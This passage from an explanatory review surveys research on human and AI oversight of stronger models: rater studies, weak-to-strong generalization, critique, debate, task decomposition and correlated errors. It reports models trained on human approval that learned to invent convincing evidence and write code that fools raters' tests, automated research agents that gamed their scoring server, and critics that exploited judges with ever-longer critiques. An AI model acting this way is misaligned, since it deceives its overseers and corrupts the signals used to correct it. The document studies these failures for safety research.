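The raters made a similar effort before and after the models were trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Training had changed the outputs, however. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and stuck to one line of argument, whereas the original often contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters had to rely on their own tests. One of its wrong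 programs passed every test raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the suite, but programs like that usually failed the first test a rater tried.

A further experiment suggests that the reward was the cause. When the researchers rewarded models for actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

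The models were small by today's standards, and the raters were non-specialists with little time. The programming result also comes from a reward that imitates human checking, not one learned from human ratings. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on model size. If people miss a certain kind of error, their approval can't train a model to avoid it, and may well train the model to make that kind of error in place of ones they would notice.

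### Expert checks at fixed points

A 2026 experiment gives a more encouraging picture of human judgement, under quite different conditions. Zhu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out social science studies from start to finish, using four datasets that ranged from the UK Biobank to population registers from Qing-dynasty China. In one version, the model did everything, including writing the code for the analysis. In the other, fixed programs prepared the data and ran the statistics, and a human researcher had to approve the work at three points:

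- the research question
- the identification strategy, meaning the argument for why the data can reveal cause and effect
- the decision to publish

The researcher had to make the early decisions before seeing the final estimates, so an attractive result could not influence those decisions. Three expert reviewers then looked for critical failures, such as invented references, impossible research questions and conclusions that did not match the statistics. They found at least one such failure in 72 of the 100 studies done without checks and in 16 of the 100 done with them. The improvement was largest for the Qing-dynasty registers, which were probably the least familiar to the model.

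That comparison changes two things at once, the human checks and the fixed programs. A smaller experiment on two of the datasets separated them, with 20 studies in each cell:

| Share of studies with a critical failure | No human checks | Human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the analysis code | 70% | 45% |
| Fixed programs run the analysis | 35% | 20% |

The human checks seem to help in both rows, but the difference is five studies in one row and three in the other, which could be due to chance. The fixed programs appear to have helped at least as much.

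The scoring also favours the checks. A flawed study counted as a success if the human researcher refused to approve it, because the flaw never reached publication. This explains why 35% of the studies in the main experiment had an unconvincing identification strategy but only 16% counted as failures. This is a reasonable way to score a safeguard, but it means that the checks succeeded partly by stopping bad research rather than by producing good research. The reviewers were not told which version a study came from, although a record that ends with a person's refusal gives a strong hint.

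In one study, the checks exposed a flaw in the model's research design. The model proposed to measure how a rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people who had joined it with people in cities. The comparison works only if the two groups were following similar trends before the scheme began, and a fixed statistical test showed clearly that they were not. The model's early drafts understated the problem. Repeated review gave it more weight, until the human researcher refused to approve the paper.

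The experts in this experiment had an easier job than the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues, who had three minutes to decide whether a finished answer was right. The experts could judge each step of the work with test results in front of them. Also, nobody had trained the model to win their approval. If a developer used thousands of such decisions as a reward, the model might learn to write unsound identification strategies that experts approve. The experiment is therefore decent evidence for using experts to catch errors, but weaker evidence for using their approval as a training signal.

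### When the experts' own answers are wrong

Models now do calculations in theoretical physics that only a few specialists could do, so it is hard to find people to mark them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in fields ranging from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. A majority vote of physicists would therefore be of little use, because most would be guessing.

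Every problem had a final answer, usually a number, that was hard to guess. With web search and software tools, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without web search it got 46. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences in score mean little.

GPT-6 Astra's score was lower at first because several of its answers did not match the experts' own. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and after these were corrected, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every such case. The experts had failed to produce the correct answer but could recognise it when a disagreement led them to look again.

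If a developer had used the original answer key as a verifiable reward, the model would have lost reward where it was right and the key was wrong. An answer key written by people is a human judgement, and for problems this hard it will contain mistakes. As the model improves, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

Rechecking only the answers on which an expert and the model disagree also misses any mistake they share. Chandra and colleagues report that some experts used AI tools to help solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely than if they had worked alone. The score of 49 could therefore be slightly too high, but it is more trustworthy than a score based on an unchecked answer key, because the experts were willing to correct their solutions.

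As in maths, a matching number does not show that the reasoning behind it is valid. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also points this out. A calculation with a checkable answer comes late in research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking. Chandra and colleagues have the impression that current agents lack physicists' taste in problems and, when asked to propose new ones, concentrate on details that people would find uninteresting, though they say they can't quantify this. Human comparisons are a natural way to judge taste, but physicists only partly agree about which problems are interesting, and a reward model trained on their comparisons would average over their disagreements.

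### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

After a computer has checked a proof, people still have to judge whether the formal statement is the intended one. In autumn 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. The pure form of the theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI gave the proof to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, whose work shows what people still had to decide.

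In a 3 November update in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also checking that the formal proof matched the version in ordinary language.

Douglas and colleagues wrote in a statement on 25 November, after checking and reporting on the proof, that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

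Here people successfully judged work that no person had managed to produce. The five experts only had to know exactly what the proof ought to prove, which is a much smaller task than verifying every step, and they were unusually well qualified for it.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. A checker would not catch this, because a proof can be valid without crediting anyone. Judging how much a result draws on earlier research requires people who know the field's history.

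Such people are scarce. The committee at first held back OpenAI's material so that it could publish an assessment alongside it. It still thinks a short delay is valuable, but it believes the physics community should set the policy, and has meanwhile released everything it had. Items that nobody has assessed yet are labelled as such. Other researchers have submitted their own work on the theory, and the committee says it cannot promise to review every submission.

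## Supervising stronger models with weaker judges

Some future work may be too difficult even for experts like those on the Yang–Mills committee to judge reliably. Developers could then train a model on unreliable judgements and hope that it ends up better than its judges, use other models to help the judges, or do both. Researchers study both approaches by pairing a capable model with a weaker supervisor, either a smaller model or a person without the relevant expertise.

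### How a student can beat its teacher

As with reward models, random mistakes in the labels do less harm than consistent ones. Suppose a teacher labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets 80% right. If its mistakes are random, a student that learned from pretraining what praise looks like can ignore them and score well above 80%. But if the teacher labels every sarcastic review as positive, the student can learn that pattern along with the intended one.

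EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, compares this to weighing evidence against a prior belief. The labels fit the teacher's flawed rule better than the true one, but pretraining biases the student towards the true one. With enough labels, the evidence outweighs this bias and the student learns the flawed rule. A student can therefore surpass its teacher only if it doesn't fit the teacher's labels too closely.

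The student may also know things that the teacher doesn't. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a teacher with 70%, and examines whether the two models' complementary knowledge explains the gain.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

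The ceiling is the score of the same strong model when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that matches its teacher gets 0, and one that matches the ceiling gets 1. PGR does not measure the size of the gap, so scores of 88, 89 and 90 would also give 0.5.

### OpenAI's 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this measure in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. The largest model they used was GPT-4 before any post-training.

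| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | PGR with the best additional methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Often above 0.5 for the largest students, about 0.25 with the smallest teacher | Nearly 0.8 with the smallest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 when the two models were closer in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels along |
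| Preferences between chatbot answers | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

The large gain on language benchmarks came from rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. EleutherAI gives a simple form of the method, in which the student's training target is

(1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to yes or no

Suppose the teacher gives a review a 70% chance of being positive, the student gives negative the higher probability, and α is 0.5. The target is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35. This is below 0.5, so the student can keep its negative prediction. The method helps if the student is usually right when it differs from the teacher, and otherwise reinforces its mistakes.

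EleutherAI repeated the experiment with a Qwen teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama student of 8 billion. The student beat the teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence method beat ordinary training on 16 of them, which could be chance, and it also did little for models of roughly this size in OpenAI's experiments. Most of EleutherAI's other modifications didn't help.

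The poor result on chatbot preferences matters most here because reward models learn from this kind of data. The 0.3 to 0.4 figure also depended on stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers could identify only because they had the correct labels. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), concludes that ordinary human feedback could scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

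### Anthropic's automated researchers

In 2026, Anthropic had AI agents look for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a Qwen student with 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23.

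Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, each with its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. They proposed methods, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted predictions to a server that returned the PGR. After five days, a total of 800 hours of work across the agents, the best method reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

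One of the agents' methods, which reached 0.93, uses the fact that swapping the order of two answers shouldn't change which one is better. It adjusts the student, without labels, to give confident verdicts that agree in both orders. It also gives more weight to teacher labels that match a signal inside the student.

The agents could submit unlimited attempts, so 0.97 is the best of many scores on the same test and is probably somewhat too high. The agents also gamed the score in several ways, and the researchers disqualified the entries they caught.

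Tests on other data are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on judging maths solutions and 0.47 on judging code. The code score was about double the human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could already judge without training, and the student was much weaker at code.

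Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the main experiment, but here the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, though the technical report describes others with higher scores. The researchers suspect the gain was small because their way of reading the model's own preferences was too crude. Until a larger trial succeeds, the study is strong evidence that agents can search for such methods cheaply, but much weaker evidence that the methods work on the models developers sell.

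### Critiques that a judge can check

The other option is to improve the judge, which researchers call scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such methods in production, so the evidence comes from experiments.

The simplest method has a model point out possible flaws or relevant evidence, so the judge only has to check specific claims instead of searching the whole answer for mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested this kind of help on people checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker with web search judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unassisted people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right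 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

The researchers then showed groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on those harder sentences. Search results and selected quotations raised the average rater's accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict did not clearly improve accuracy overall. Raters did better when the verdict was right, but they followed it too often when it was wrong.

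Using the AI's verdict where it was confident, and otherwise the vote of people who were shown the quotations, gave 91.3% accuracy. With people who had no help, accuracy was 89.3%. Some of the difference may come from practice, since raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the same combination reached 90.3% with more experienced raters who had no help. The quotations no longer made a clear difference to these raters, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

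Earlier work on critiques also had mixed results. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes, did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than the model alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether adding a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one. The stronger model solved programming or logic problems and argued for its solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Adding a critic raised the judge's score, which gave equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three pairings where the judge improved, the rate at which it accepted incorrect solutions fell by 7 to 10 points.

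The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it failed to help, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. Further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can test both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

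A judge who can't assess a critique could ask for a critique of the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this worked in experiments with people. It says this is probably because each level moves the judge's attention from details to more general principles, and because people are often better at comparing things than at rating them.

### Debate between models

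In a debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, but the method depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent test with people. Across the experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read short arguments exchanged by two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In another condition, a single copy argued for one statement and answered questions.

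| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual judgements | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement for individual judges looks larger than it is, because judges who dropped a false belief and then guessed would also improve, from 41.3% to about 50%. The final score is less than 8 points above guessing and about 9 points above the score with one adviser.

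Still, the debate raised the average judge's accuracy above 50%, the point at which voting starts to help. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes by grouping judgements they had already collected. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help. Accuracy rose to 75% when the researchers kept only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but these made up just over a quarter of the total.

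Debate did not help reliably when models were the judges. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly. Debate doesn't always help people either. In the fact-checking experiment, raters who saw the AI argue for both verdicts did no better than raters without help.

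Those experiments use debate only to judge answers. Training is a harder test because the model can learn to exploit the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The judge did not see the correct answers. In the baseline, it read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, it also read a critique by a second copy of the trained model, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

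| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. PGR is usually measured from the teacher's own performance instead. The teacher, Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the problems itself, so by that measure the critic raised PGR from about 0.56 to 0.76.

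The more useful result is that accuracy did not fall as training continued with the critic. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the over-optimisation experiments described earlier. A developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training to avoid this. The critic could also exploit the judge, however. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but also prevented longer explanations that might have helped the judge.

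### Splitting a task into parts

A person who can't judge a whole piece of work may be able to judge small parts of it. In recursive task decomposition, a model divides the task until people can assess each part, and then combines their judgements.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this with human raters. They had 416 people judge 3,957 items, ranging from factual questions to records of agents that might have acted unsafely. Gemini split each item into parts, filled in suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. The answer to each item was the most common one among three raters.

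| Human accuracy | Without help | With the task split |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items that Gemini got wrong by itself | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Assistance made the raters slightly more accurate overall but less useful as a check on the model, because they became much worse at the items where they could have corrected it. If a perfect referee chose the right answer whenever either Gemini or the raters had it, accuracy would be 76.6% with unassisted raters and, judging from the figures in the table, only about 71% with assisted ones.

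The design probably explains part of this. In one dataset, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. A design that left more of the work to people might do better. Shi and colleagues also warn that the comparison does not establish cause and effect.

Splitting can also help get a person's decisions before the work begins. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) had a model turn a vague request for a website into a tree of small choices. Users picked or ranked options and could answer "don't know". With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting specification met 55.4% of the user's hidden requirements, compared with 35.9% after an ordinary conversation. The paper reports this as a 54% improvement. However, Google's coding tool met 46.4% without asking the user anything, and the gain over that better baseline is about a fifth.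 Another model simulated most of the users, though the researchers ran some checks with people.

Some questions cross several fields, so no single expert can answer them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method in which each specialist only has to rule out an option that is wrong in their own field. These partial judgements can help train a model and estimate its accuracy.

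### From easy cases to hard ones

People can often label easy examples reliably even when they can't label hard ones. In easy-to-hard generalisation, a developer trains a model only on the easy examples and relies on it to apply what it learned to the hard ones. For example, a model might learn to spot faulty reasoning in short proofs that students can check, then look for it in proofs that only a few specialists can follow.

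Anthropic's coding test is partly an easy-to-hard experiment, since the student trained on easy and medium problems and the test included harder ones. The best method's PGR of 0.47 doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, because it combines results on easier and harder problems and also reflects the teacher's wrong labels. The experiment also had no human judges. The evidence for easy-to-hard training is therefore weaker than the evidence for critique or debate.

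Good performance on easy cases also can't show that the model applies the intended rule to hard ones. A model that learned to recognise sound proofs could get the same score on the easy set as one that learned to recognise proofs students would approve. To tell them apart, a developer needs some hard cases with reliable answers, or a theory that predicts how the model will generalise.

### Disputed parts and shared mistakes

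In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that these methods may fail where people would need them most. They consider a plan in which AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe. Their argument applies even if the agents sabotage nothing.

They first object that splitting a task can leave the hard judgement in one of the parts. Suppose the evidence about a new model includes an experiment on a smaller model that researchers deliberately trained to deceive. Someone still has to decide how much that experiment reveals about the new model. Experts may disagree, and if they get this wrong, every conclusion that depends on their answer may be wrong too.

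Their other objection is that the errors in different parts are correlated. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if they all rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong if it were, that chance is at least 5%. Human reviewers already share biases, and AI agents may also share weights, training data and reward models.

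(Correlation does most harm when the parts are meant to back each other up. If a conclusion instead needs all of 20 parts to be right, and each has a 95% chance of being right, independent errors would leave only a 36% chance that they all are. Errors that always occurred together would leave a 95% chance. A method for combining judgements therefore has to know which kind of argument it is dealing with.)

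One reply is that splitting can still be useful when a part is disputed. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, provided that people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. Whether they can is an open question for this kind of research. Shi and colleagues found that people's corrections became rarer even on tasks with known answers, which is a reason for caution.

A second approach is to use judges who make different mistakes. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models from different companies. People therefore add information that another model would not, even when they are no more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied model judges from 58.3% to 64.3%, while panels of copies of one model became slightly less accurate.

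But it may be hard to find good judges that make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-judge jury from five strong small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than its best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

Another reply is to represent the shared assumptions explicitly. Safety engineers already use networks of probabilities to trace which pieces of evidence depend on each other. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing such techniques and having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check properly. They propose testing these ideas on finished research whose outcome the agents don't know. The plans are sensible but so far only proposals, and a network can include only the dependencies that someone has noticed.

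Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to assess work that is hard to verify. That might eventually answer the objection, but a developer would first have to show that the method works on such tasks, where PGR can't be measured.

### How the tests differ from judging superhuman work

The experimenters in all these studies had answers they could treat as correct. They needed these answers to calculate the results, and often used them to develop the methods too. Anthropic's agents, for example, improved their methods by watching a score based on the correct labels, but people supervising superhuman work would not have such a score.

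Even limited use of the correct answers can affect the results. On OpenAI's language benchmarks, stopping training when true accuracy peaked raised PGR by about 10 percentage points compared with stopping according to the teacher's labels. EleutherAI concludes that even if a model generalises as intended, someone still has to verify it with a better source of truth than ordinary human supervision.

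The students had also learned much about the tasks before the weak teacher labelled anything. Their pretraining text contained people's explanations of science, ethics and ordinary language, so the labels only had to indicate which existing abilities to use. A superhuman ability might have no counterpart in human text and so be harder to bring out. Some evidence suggests that this problem isn't fatal. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for a stronger vision model that had learned from images without any labels. The stronger model still did considerably better than AlexNet.

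The teacher's mistakes may be easier to copy when the teacher is human. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied a small model's errors less than smaller students did, perhaps because their pretraining had not taught them to imitate small models. But language models do learn during pretraining to predict what people write, including their mistakes. A superhuman model trained on human judgements might therefore learn to give the answer people would approve of, even when it could give a better one.
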